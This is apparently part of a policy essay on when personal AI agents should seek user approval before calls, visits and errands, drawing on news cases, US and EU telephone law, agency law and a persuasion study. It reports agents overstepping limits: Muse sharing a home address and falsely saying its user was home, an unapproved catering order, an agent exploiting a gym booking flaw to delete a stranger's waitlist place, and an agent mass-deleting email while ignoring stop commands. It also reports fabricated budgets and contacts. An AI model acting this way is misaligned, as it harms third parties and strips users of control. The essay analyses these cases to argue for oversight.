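One argument for unsupervised calls is that the user can check them afterwards. Where the law allows, the agent can record the call, and the user can read a transcript and have the agent phone again if something went wrong. Mitra already gives its user a summary, a full transcript and the recording. If a receptionist books the wrong Thursday or misspells the patient's name, a second call that afternoon can fix the mistake in a few minutes. Most errors in routine bookings are probably of this kind.

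But someone has to notice the error first. The agent's summary will repeat whatever the agent misunderstood, and a transcript may repeat it too if it comes from the same speech recognition that misheard the receptionist. "Forty dollars" would then appear as "fourteen" in both, and only the recording would reveal the mistake. Even an accurate transcript covers only what the two parties said. OpenAI warns developers in its guide to evaluating voice agents that checking only the transcript or the final response misses important failures, and tells them to check what the agent's tools did and the application's final state. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test with simulated bank customers, grades agents this way, by comparing what they say with the bank's records. The patient can make that kind of comparison only if the clinic sends her a confirmation, so a text or email confirmation is a better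 safeguard than a transcript.

The second call can also fail. The best system in DuplexWorld succeeded in 49 percent of single attempts. If failures were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed in about 87 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.51³). The actual figure was 69 percent, which suggests that the system tended to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. The system had no record of its earlier failures, so an agent calling to correct a known mistake might do better, but if it misheard a receptionist because of her accent, it may well mishear her again.

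Other errors can remain even after a second call. If the agent accepted the Monday slot, calling back to cancel triggers the $40 charge, which the clinic may or may not waive. If the agent canceled the patient's old appointment before booking a new one, someone else may have taken the old slot by the time she reads the transcript. And if the agent reached a wrong number and told a stranger which treatment she was coming in for, calling back can't undo the disclosure.

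## Meetings, deliveries and errands: when an agent sends people somewhere

Agents usually arrange visits and deliveries in writing, so asking first should be easier than on the phone, because the user could read and approve each message before it goes out. But in September 2026, Meta's agent Muse brought a stranger to its user's home without the user knowing anyone was coming.

### The keyboard sale

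The user was Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), he wanted to sell a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers to see whether it could spare him some bargaining. He later posted screenshots of what followed. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* describes the agent's conversation with the buyer, and SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds details of the visit. The exact times come from Muse's message to Robb.

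1. A buyer gets in touch about the keyboard, and Muse answers from Robb's account.
2. Muse accepts the buyer's offer, which Robb later calls a lowball price.
3. Muse agrees to a pickup and gives the buyer Robb's home address. This is the first step that a rule about physical meetings should have stopped.
4. The buyer says that he will try to come that night between eight and ten, and that he will send a message before he arrives.
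5. He reaches the building at about 9:15, writes several times and sends a photograph of the entrance. Nobody comes down.
6. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account tells him, "Yep I'm here!"
7. He leaves at 9:38 without the keyboard and gives Robb a negative rating.
8. Muse apologizes to him in Robb's name, offers to try again another day, and then explains to Robb what has happened.

Muse arguably should have asked at step 2 as well, but only because accepting the offer committed Robb to a price. Nobody had to go anywhere yet, and the two men could still have met at a café. Step 4 was too late because the buyer already had the address, though a question about the time might have saved him the trip.

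Muse could have asked the buyer when he would like to collect the keyboard without disclosing anything or sending anyone anywhere. It could then have asked Robb about the price, place and time in one question, and Robb could have agreed, named another evening or suggested meeting somewhere else.

The reply at 9:27 was a separate mistake, and Robb's approval of the pickup wouldn't have prevented it. Robb might have approved a visit between eight and ten and then gone out for milk at twenty past nine. The agent told the buyer where Robb was without confirming it, and the buyer stayed another eleven minutes. An agent that arranges meetings also has to check with its user before telling anyone that the user is there.

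Every message in the exchange was text, so neither a rule limited to phone calls nor the channel test would have covered any part of the sale. The effect test applies at step 3, as long as the agent recognizes that sending a buyer an address invites them to come.

### What Robb had allowed

Whether Muse exceeded its permissions is less clear. As the story spread, David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote that the company's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that the agent was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports Robb's reply that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already shown up. Singleton's statement didn't settle the matter because it concerned earlier complaints. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident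 is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots couldn't settle it either, since they couldn't show what he had authorized beforehand.

By October, it was known that the agent had asked Robb during setup whether it could message Marketplace buyers once or permanently, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". SMARTmania reports that Muse then used a prepared reply containing a pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He still expected the agent to check with him before accepting any particular offer. According to the same report, Meta later said its review had found no breach of the privacy rules he had set. Robb said the company had promised to explain more clearly what such a permission covers.

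Meta could therefore say that Robb had given permission, and Robb could say that he had never approved the visit, without either of them lying. He had given standing permission for a type of message, some of which could bring people to his door. His complaint about the address is the weaker of the two, because a pickup address in a reply template has little use except to tell buyers where to come. But a seller can be willing to have buyers collect things from his home and still want to know which buyer is coming tonight.

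The analog-world rule supports him on that point because it depends on what an action leads to. A user who has allowed messages hasn't allowed visits, so the agent should still have asked. It is unclear whether the permission prompt mentioned accepting offers, or whether Muse treated permission to send messages as permission to agree to whatever the messages contained.

Meta had built a check into Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a second agent called the Sentinel. It runs separately from Muse on the same machine, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed. Meta also promises that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Neither example matches Robb's case, because he was selling through Marketplace messages. If the Sentinel counted "Allow Always" as his answer,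 it would have let the address through while working as designed. A check in separate software is hard to bypass, but it can't protect a user who has granted a broader permission than he realized.

The permission doesn't explain everything that went wrong. For another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, whose story the Los Angeles Times carried. An agent that can't keep to a stated price may also break a stated rule about visitors, so a rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent gives limited protection. After the visit, Robb gave Muse such an instruction, telling it not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He later disconnected it from most of his apps.

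### What can go wrong when someone turns up

Nobody was hurt. Robb lives in a building with security, and he and the buyer cleared up the misunderstanding. According to SMARTmania, the buyer later came back and bought something else from him. Robb said it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. The buyer was also at risk, since he went to an unfamiliar address at night on instructions generated by software.

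444's Hungarian article *Flörtölő chatbotokat kreált a Meta saját mesterséges intelligenciája* (2025) recalls a much worse case, reported by Reuters. A 76-year-old man from New Jersey with mental health difficulties died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The chatbot wasn't running an errand for anyone, so a rule requiring a user's approval would not have protected him. But the case shows that a written invitation from software can be enough to make someone travel.

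Disclosing an address does harm even if nobody visits. Robb could have called off the sale before 9:15, but he couldn't have taken back the address. The buyer also learned that nobody came to the door at that hour. An annoyed stranger who knows where someone lives and that he may be out poses a risk that a wrong price or a misspelled name doesn't create.

Wasted travel is a smaller harm but probably a more common one. The buyer lost an evening, and Robb got a bad rating for missing an appointment he hadn't known about. Unlike a wrong chat message, which takes a few seconds to correct, a wasted trip across town takes time that the person can't get back.

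All these risks are worse because the agent can't see what is happening at the location. A friend selling the keyboard for Robb would have phoned him as soon as the buyer wrote that he was outside. Muse had the buyer's messages and, according to SMARTmania, a photograph of the entrance, but it couldn't tell from either whether Robb was upstairs.

### Events that agents organized

These problems multiply when an agent organizes an event, because it has to get many people and deliveries to the same place at the same time. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, had a team of seven agents organize a tech networking event, with three humans overseeing them. Semafor learned of it when one of the agents, Gaskell, emailed a journalist there to pitch the story. Gaskell refused to tell her which other reporters it had contacted, saying the information was confidential.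 When she asked for the raw logs of its actions, it handed over the reporters' names and some of their emails.

It also revealed that another agent had placed a catering order for £1,426 (about $1,900) without approval and had lost its email access as a result. This account comes from an agent, and Semafor doesn't report whether the caterer delivered or who paid. If the account is accurate, three overseers were not enough, because none of them had to approve the order before it went out. Taking away the agent's email was a blunt remedy, since it would block harmless messages, such as a question about vegetarian options, as well as another order by email.

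The AI Village's event in San Francisco in June 2025 went better. In this project, the organization AI Digest gives several agents a computer each, internet access and a common goal, and lets the public talk to them in a group chat. This time the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people gathered in Dolores Park on June 18, heard the story and voted on how it should continue. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a timeline that a language model summarized, puts the number at about 25.

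On their own, the agents had made little progress in finding a venue. OpenAI's o3, which was responsible for the search, made up a budget and sent only one email to a venue in 26 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with another venue before learning that it cost $7,500. When a library didn't answer their emails, the agents decided to call, but they couldn't speak, so Sonnet asked the organizers to call. A visitor to the chat volunteered instead, then noticed that the agents could book online. The agents also spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up, even though several people told them it didn't exist.

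Humans rescued the event several times. Around the twentieth day, the organizers told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, which o3 did immediately. The organizers also supplied someone to livestream the evening, and a member of the public pointed out that the sign-up form was broken. Larissa Schiavo made the most important contribution. She answered a tweet from Sonnet the day before the event and agreed to run it on site.

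Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* describes how close the reading came to failing. After Sonnet's first reply, she sent three emails asking for the materials and got no answer, because the agents were offline. She went anyway, with a laptop and her own satellite internet connection. The slides reached her at 6:08 pm, for a 6:30 arrival. During the reading, one of the audience's votes led to a part of the story that made no sense, so she told the agents in the chat and waited while they edited the slides. One person in the audience said they had flown in from Austin, Texas. If Schiavo had treated the silence as a cancellation, that person would have made the trip and found people standing in a park but no reading.

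The agents sent their invitations without anyone approving each one, but the circumstances limited the harm. They invited people to a public park, so nobody's home address was involved, and they had no money to spend. Much of the audience consisted of people Schiavo knew, including others interested in AI safety, who expected the evening might be odd. Most importantly, a helper on site could see what was going wrong, which partly made up for the lack of approval beforehand. A private seller like Robb can't have a helper waiting in the lobby.

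For a second event, in June 2026, AI Digest made that role official. Schiavo worked with the agents for a week, held a budget of $1,000 to spend at their request, and had the right to push back on their plans. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that she signed the venue's rental agreement herself. An agent that wanted a caterer had to persuade a human first, whereas the agent in Nazir's team could place the order alone. This arrangement is close to the analog-world rule for purchases, with whoever holds the money enforcing the check.

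The agents planned more competently than they had the year before. One of them noticed that the venue address had 29th Street instead of 26th before it went onto every flyer, which could have sent guests three blocks away. During the event, though, the agents still couldn't follow what was happening in the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as cloth or a strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle. One agent also took 69 seconds to respond to its cue for the opening welcome. These details come from a summary that another Claude model wrote, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

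### Agents that hire people

An agent that needs something done in the physical world can also book a person to do it. The startup RentAHuman offers this as a service. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* lists jobs such as photographing a school building to show its condition, putting up signs at colleges, and eating at a new restaurant to describe how the food looks and tastes.

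Bhatt gives no figures for how many people agents have booked, how much those people earn or how often a job goes wrong. His examples show what kinds of work the service covers, but not whether agents use it every day or mainly as a curiosity.

Only the effect test covers such a booking, as with a plumber booked online. A worker who signs up has at least chosen to take such jobs, unlike Robb's buyer, who couldn't reliably tell which messages came from software, but the people at the destination have made no such choice. School staff who see a stranger photographing their building may well ask what he is doing, and he may know only that an agent ordered pictures. The user may not know that her agent ordered them unless it asked her first.

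An agent that can't observe a place itself can partly make up for this by hiring someone to go. A person in the restaurant can report that the soup was cold, for example. But the agent still depends on that person's word, and it can't easily tell a careful report from one by someone who never went.

Sometimes the agent needs only its own user to look at something. In one of Bhatt's hypothetical examples, a user photographs a dented package, and her agent files a complaint, requests a replacement and schedules a pickup for the return. Two couriers may now come to her door. A courier is less worrying than an unknown buyer, because the delivery company knows whom it sent and where, and the user can usually change the day. But if she has to be at home, the agent needs to ask her about the time, for the same reason that Muse should have asked Robb.

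### How often this happens

The cases above are anecdotes, and several of them became news because they were strange. They show what can happen when an agent sends someone somewhere, but not how likely it is. Tests of voice agents count failures over a fixed set of tasks, but the reports on Robb, the Manchester agents and RentAHuman don't include enough information to calculate a similar failure rate for visits and errands.

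The broadest evidence about Muse comes from inside Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts describing unwanted actions by the agent since its launch. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems. Employees wrote, for example, that Muse had messaged them about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. A Meta spokesperson called the examples isolated incidents and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts to hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the information.

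The same article puts downloads of Muse at more than 10 million, but dividing the posts by the downloads wouldn't give a meaningful rate. The posts came from employees who noticed something and chose to report it, while the downloads include people who may never have let Muse arrange anything. Calculating a useful rate would require counting the visits, deliveries and meetings that agents arranged, and finding the share that the user didn't want or that failed on the day. Singleton mentioned similar reports, which suggests that Robb wasn't the first to complain, but didn't say how many there had been.

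## The other party: consent, disclosure and responsibility

Unlike Robb, the buyer who waited outside Robb's building had not chosen to use Muse. Even if Muse had checked with Robb first, the buyer would have had no say in whether he dealt with software. Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that a user can give permission for herself but not for the people her agent contacts.

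Bhatt's main example involves OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can contact people through messaging apps without being told to. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. In Bhatt's view, each employee who answered took part in a survey without agreeing to it.

If each call lasted two minutes, the restaurants' employees together spent two hours and forty minutes answering. A person making the calls herself would have needed at least as long, and would probably have given up after five or six. Boredom would have limited how much of other people's time she used, and the agent removes that limit. Bhatt therefore wants designers to take into account how much human attention an agent uses. He proposes an hourly cap on the questions an agent can ask people, and a log of whom it asked, what it asked and what it did with the answer.

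The cap would help most when an agent keeps contacting the same few people, such as the senior nurse in another of Bhatt's examples, whom a scheduling agent asks how busy a consultant is. It would do little for the restaurants, because at ten calls an hour the agent would still phone all 80 in a working day. The burden on a restaurant depends on how many different agents phone it, which a limit on any single agent can't control. Google or Meta could limit how often its own agents call one business, but neither would know about the other's calls.

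The consent argument is also weaker when the other party is a business. A restaurant publishes its number so that strangers will call, and a diner with a nut allergy doesn't get permission before asking about the sauce. If her agent calls with the same question, the employee has consented about as much as if she had called herself. An objection on the restaurant's behalf has to rest on the number of calls or on a right to know that the caller is software.

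The argument is stronger for private individuals. Bhatt imagines an agent that needs its user's Social Security number for a credit card application while the user is in a meeting. It has learned from her messages that her mother knows the number and usually answers, so it calls her mother. The mother never installed the agent, and it chose her only because she was likely to respond quickly.

### What the user's approval does for other people

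Asking the user first would probably have prevented that call, since most people would rather wait until a meeting ends than have software ask their mother for a Social Security number. But asking might not have prevented the restaurant calls. The user doesn't know the employees, benefits from every answer and bears none of the burden, so she could approve all 80 calls with a single yes. Asking the user protects the other party only as far as the user cares about them, so it protects friends and relatives better than strangers.

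Asking the user for approval may help the people being called a little. A request that mentions 80 calls might make the user reconsider, and if a restaurant complains, the user made the decision and can answer for it. But the employee who picks up still has no choice. To give her one, the agent would have to say that it is an AI at the start of the call and accept a refusal. A company could adopt either of these safeguards without the other.

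### Telephone law in the United States

American law already requires consent from the person called for some AI phone calls, and a user's approval can't replace it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules. The FCC's February 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial and made no exception for software that converses as a live human caller would.

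In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts hearing civil suits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. The FCC's ruling cites a federal appeals court that had already described AI-generated voices as a kind of artificial voice.

Whether an agent needs consent depends on the kind of line it calls. The eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the online text of the FCC's rules as of 20 July 2026, requires consent for any non-emergency call to a mobile number, an emergency line or a hospital patient's room. An agent can call a home landline without consent up to three times in 30 days if it isn't selling anything and stops when asked. Neither of these rules covers ordinary business landlines.

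The patient's agent can therefore phone the dentist's front desk without the clinic's consent, as long as it doesn't dial an emergency line. Most of the 80 restaurants probably had no right to be asked for consent either. A plumber who works alone and answers on his mobile does have that right. He may have given consent by advertising the number, but this is open to argument because the rules define only the written consent that telemarketers need. Bhatt's imagined mother has the clearest protection, because the law requires her own consent, not her daughter's, for the agent to call her mobile.

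These distinctions have little to do with how much a call disturbs someone. The rules group mobile phones with services that charge the person who answers, though few Americans still pay for incoming calls. An automated call may bother a receptionist at a busy desk more than it bothers a plumber answering his mobile at lunch, but the caller needs consent only from the plumber.

A separate requirement, which also covers business lines, says that the caller must name the person or business responsible for the call at the start of an artificial-voice message and give a phone number during or after it. The rules don't make clear whether the responsible party is the patient or the company whose software dials. They also don't require the caller to mention AI. A later FCC proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, would have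 added that duty, but the July 2026 text of the rules doesn't include it.

More recent proposals would only partly change this. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order prepared for the commission's meeting on 30 September, mainly concerns how people withdraw consent. The rules in force in July let people do so in any reasonable way, but the draft would let callers designate a single method. The draft also defines a robocall as any call with an artificial voice, which would include a single call from a personal agent. In Congress, H.R. 1027 would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it in May among the bills introduced.

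The privacy organization EPIC has urged the FCC to go further and require explicit consent before any call with interactive AI, and disclosure during it. EPIC accepts that the risk varies, since many AI-voiced calls only tell someone the time of an appointment. Google's Call for Me and Muse would both fall under this rule because they hold conversations. A user's agent could no longer call a restaurant it had never dealt with, unless publishing a phone number counted as explicit consent.

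The strictest federal rules apply to telemarketing, which the FCC defines as calling to encourage someone to buy or rent something. A telemarketer who uses an artificial voice needs the person's written consent to call a home or mobile number. The dental patient is a customer, so these rules don't apply to her agent. They might have applied to Robb's agent because, on a literal reading, phoning a private buyer to sell him a used keyboard is telemarketing, even if the agent makes only one call.

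### Disclosure in Europe and recording in the states

The European Union starts from disclosure instead of consent. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to tell people that they are interacting with AI (the date is from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* on 20 July 2026. They aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act.

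The duty to disclose applies whether an agent is talking to the person who instructed it or to someone else it encounters while carrying out the task, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines. The agent has to disclose what it is if its provider can't reliably rule out that it will come into contact with people. When the European Commission (2026) announced the final version, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen named AI agents alongside chatbots as systems that interact with people. According to another law firm, William Fry, the guidelines include voice tools as examples and make only a narrow exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious.

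The Slovenian regulator AKOS adds that communication between the system and the person must be direct. A call to a receptionist meets that condition, but a call that reaches only an automated menu does not, because no person is on the line.

A receptionist in Lyon is therefore entitled to know that the caller is software, even if the patient has given the agent standing permission to call. The receptionist has no right to be asked beforehand, so her remedy is to hang up. For now, the duty to disclose has little effect on Call for Me and Muse, since both are limited to the United States.

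State laws in the US vary widely. California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. It covers only bots that communicate online, so it doesn't apply to phone calls. Recording laws matter more to a calling agent. Federal law allows a call to be recorded if one participant consents, while California requires everyone's consent if the call is confidential. It is less certain whether a live transcript counts as a recording, or whether a user who isn't on the line counts as a participant.

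Muse's developers seem to have considered disclosure. Matt Schlicht of Meta posted a re-creation of Muse's call to the Volvo dealership. In it, Muse said that it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the call but, as Engadget observed, didn't explicitly identify itself as an AI. Naming Schlicht partly meets the federal identification rule. The same opening would probably fall short in Europe, because a human assistant could say the same thing and so it doesn't make clear that the caller is an AI.

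The table compares how these rules would apply to three one-off calls that an agent makes for a consumer.

| Rule | Dentist's landline, to move an appointment | Plumber's mobile, to book a repair | Private buyer's mobile, to sell a keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consent for artificial voices | Not required, except on emergency lines | Required | Required in writing |
| Federal duty to name who is responsible | Applies | Applies | Applies |
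| Federal telemarketing rules | Don't apply | Don't apply | Apply on a literal reading |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Applies if the call is in the EU | Applies if the call is in the EU | Applies if the call is in the EU |
| California's bot law | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California's recording law | Applies if the agent records a confidential call | Applies if the agent records a confidential call | Applies if the agent records a confidential call |

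None of these rules requires the agent to ask its user. They create duties to the other party, which a company has to meet even if the user has allowed her agent to make any call.

### Whether a spoken promise binds the user

In the Friday call to the dentist, the receptionist offered the patient's agent a Monday slot with a $40 charge for late cancellation. If the agent accepts, the clinic may expect the patient to pay that charge if they cancel late.

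If the assistant were human, agency law would decide the matter. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may affect the principal's legal relations while under the principal's control. An assistant has *actual authority* to do what the patient has allowed, and accepting Monday goes beyond that.

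The assistant could still bind the patient through *apparent authority*, which exists when something the patient herself said or did leads the clinic to reasonably believe that the assistant may accept. The assistant's own assurance isn't enough. If the same assistant had booked the patient's last three check-ups, and she had kept them all and never told the clinic about any limits, the clinic would have a fairly good case for the $40. The case would be weak if this was the assistant's first call. The patient could also approve the deal afterwards, for example by keeping the Monday appointment after learning about the charge.

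Agency law fits software badly because it concerns relationships between people. A court might instead treat the software as a tool, like a fax machine, and its words as the patient's own. That could bind her more tightly than agency law would, since someone who faxes the wrong date can't easily argue that the machine lacked authority to send it.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms, then look for technical ways to avoid them. To keep agents within their authority, they rely partly on APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. For example, a booking website could refuse to confirm a slot that carries a charge until the user has ticked a box. A phone call has no such control, because the receptionist can propose anything and the agent can agree to it.

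In the best-known precedent, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable in 2024 after the airline's own customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The dental patient's position is different because she didn't build the agent or put it on a website for customers to consult, and it accepted an offer instead of giving wrong information. The case makes it harder to argue that nobody is responsible for what a machine says, but it doesn't establish that she owes the $40.

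Many such disputes will never reach a court. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honored the prices his AI tools had quoted by mistake. A clinic that thinks a patient owes it $40 will probably add it to her next bill. An agent could prevent much of the confusion by telling the receptionist at the start that it can book only Thursday or Friday morning and must check before agreeing to anything else. The clinic could then hardly claim it believed the agent was free to accept Monday.

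The user's approval also affects her liability. If the patient had approved any slot next week and any charge up to $50, the agent would have been acting within her instructions when it accepted, and she would have little ground for refusing to pay. Bhatt objects to approval shifting liability to the user. He claims that agents collect confirmations to protect their developers, and cites OpenAI's Operator, which chose the items in an online order but handed control back to the user for payment. He wants the developer to remain accountable when an agent asks someone to confirm a decision in order to shift responsibility, and he denies that clicking yes amounts to informed consent.

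Bhatt offers no evidence about the developers' motives, and a stop at checkout also gives the user a chance to catch a wrong item. His proposal makes most sense if it concerns who ultimately pays. The clinic dealt with someone calling in the patient's name and can reasonably seek payment from her first. But if she approved a call about Thursday and the agent misheard the charge, her approval didn't cover that mistake, so she would have a fair claim against the company that built the agent. If her approval made her liable for all the agent's mistakes, the company would have less reason to fix its speech recognition.

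### How businesses respond

A business that doesn't want to deal with software can hang up. Under30CEO (2026), a website for entrepreneurs, claims without giving figures that plenty of businesses already do so when they discover the caller is AI. Many people also hung up on Mitra in Journal du Net's small test. Neither account shows how much of the reaction came from dislike of AI and how much from an awkward conversation. Separating the two would take an experiment in which similar agents made similar calls and only some of them said they were AI.

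If disclosure does lead people to hang up, the receptionist's interests conflict with those of the user and the company selling the agent. She can refuse to talk to software only if she knows the caller is software, while they both want her to stay on the line. Asking the user won't resolve this, because the user may prefer an opening as vague as the one in the Volvo call.

Under30CEO advises businesses against automatically hanging up on AI agents, since an agent booking a $200 appointment represents a customer who will pay. It suggests giving employees a short script for checking the customer's name, confirming the details and reading back the booking. However good the agent is, reading back the booking gives both sides a chance to catch a misheard day or price. Businesses should also decide in advance which requests still need a person, such as refunds and account changes, and make sure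 confirmation texts and deposit rules reach the customer herself.

The website also recommends online booking links, which would save receptionists time by letting agents finish simple tasks without phoning. Another suggestion is to let software answer routine calls. Nobody has to attend to a call between two programs, but what they arrange still affects the clinic and the patient. According to Under30CEO, regulators and platforms have yet to settle how a business could opt out of calls from agents.

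### What the persuasion study implies for calls

An employee may find it hard to refuse a request even when she knows she is talking to software. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and some of those debaters were world champions.

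Every conversation took place in text, so the results don't show how persuasive an agent would be on the phone. Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation for the AI's advantage suggests that much of it would disappear on a call. The AI sent an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Saying 294 words takes about two minutes at an ordinary pace, and a receptionist would interrupt long before the end.

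But an agent can do harm even without an advantage over experts. The slowed-down AI matched debaters who had shifted opinions by 9.7 points, whereas ordinary people in the first experiment shifted them by 4.7. The comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, but it suggests that an agent limited to human speed could still argue better than most customers. Speech is also much faster than the roughly 36 words a minute that the slowed-down AI produced. Hackenburg and colleagues leave voice to future research and note that people may be more or less persuasive when they speak.

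The last experiment also measured donations. After a chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. That fading would do little to protect a receptionist, who decides on the spot whether to waive a fee or fit in a patient.

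Participants also had trouble recognizing false claims. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An agent that invented a reason why its user urgently needed Thursday might therefore get the slot instead of a patient who really needed it.

Unlike a dentist's receptionist, the participants had volunteered for a paid study, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. An agent on a routine errand may have no instruction to argue, but some users will give it one. A patient who tells her agent to get a cancellation charge waived benefits if it pushes hard, so asking for her approval before the call doesn't protect the receptionist from that pressure.

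## The case for asking first: harm that cannot be undone, expected loss and fixed categories

Asking the user does little to protect a receptionist from a pushy agent, so the case for the rule has to rest mainly on errors that the user would stop if she heard about them in time. The argument needs four premises:

1. Errors with live or physical effects are harder to undo than errors on a screen.
2. The agent can't reliably tell which of its own actions are dangerous.
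3. The user would catch enough of the errors if the agent asked her first.
4. Asking costs less than the harm it prevents.

Each premise supports a different part of the rule. If digital errors were as hard to undo as errors made by phone, there would be less reason to treat a phone call more strictly than an email. If the agent could pick out the dangerous calls, it could ask about those and make the rest without asking. And if the user approved everything without noticing mistakes, the questions would only waste her time.

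### Digital errors that the agent couldn't undo

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had told his agent to book him into popular morning classes at his gym. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model, according to The Indian Express. It found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent told him that it had canceled the first person's place on the list to test whether the software would allow it, and that Andrew was now third.

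The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked his question, whereas The Indian Express says it did so afterwards. Either way, Andrew asked what was possible and did not tell the agent to remove anyone.

He then told the agent to put the stranger back on the list, but it couldn't. Cyber Daily quotes the agent as saying that the stranger would have to rejoin at the end. The agent apologized and promised to try a dry run next time instead of a live request.

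The agent did everything in this episode through software, without anyone speaking. The error was still harder to repair than most mistaken dental bookings, which a second call can fix. A place in a queue depends on when someone joined, and the agent had found a way to delete places but no way to restore them. The gym's staff might have been able to restore the place by hand, in which case a phone call could have fixed the error.

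The story may not be accurate in every detail. Security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, repeated it as a real instance of a hypothetical from his talks, but some readers were skeptical. One pointed out that the gym must have exposed its whole waiting list to the internet. The booking company declined to discuss specific security matters with Cyber Daily. Even as a hypothetical, the case is a good counterexample, because a booking system can easily let users delete something they can't restore.

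The analog-world rule would probably not have stopped the agent. The channel test does not cover the cancellation, and the effect test covers it only if a change in who might attend a class counts as moving people. The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, recommended that a human review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may interact with third-party services or other users. This boundary covers the waiting list, but also nearly every errand a personal agent runs.

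In the second counterexample, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to archive old email from some of her accounts (Tom's Hardware, *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*). She had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk and kept going when she ordered it to stop from her phone. She had to run to the computer it was working on (Krebs on Security, 2026).

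Her case is weaker evidence about reversibility, since many email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for weeks. It does show how quickly digital errors can accumulate, because an agent can delete hundreds of emails in seconds. A phone agent makes mistakes only as fast as the conversation moves, so a user who follows the transcript may be able to interrupt.

Yue had the right to stop the agent but no working way to do it from her phone. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code reports of AI harm, and 1,213 incidents remained after screening. Where someone was in a position to stop an agent but nobody did, the technical means were missing more often than the legal authority, as in Yue's case.

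The premise about reversibility therefore holds only as a tendency. Calls and visits always involve something outside the user's control, while digital actions do so only sometimes. Software often keeps a copy of whatever an agent changes on the user's own machine, so the user can undo the change. Nobody can undo the effect of a call on a receptionist or of an email on a stranger who has read it. Irreversibility alone would justify a rule about contacting other people in any medium, like the one Anthropic built into Duet. To justify treating calls more strictly than emails, a designer also has to rely on the fact that nobody can check the agent's words before it says them.

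### Agents that know a risk and act anyway

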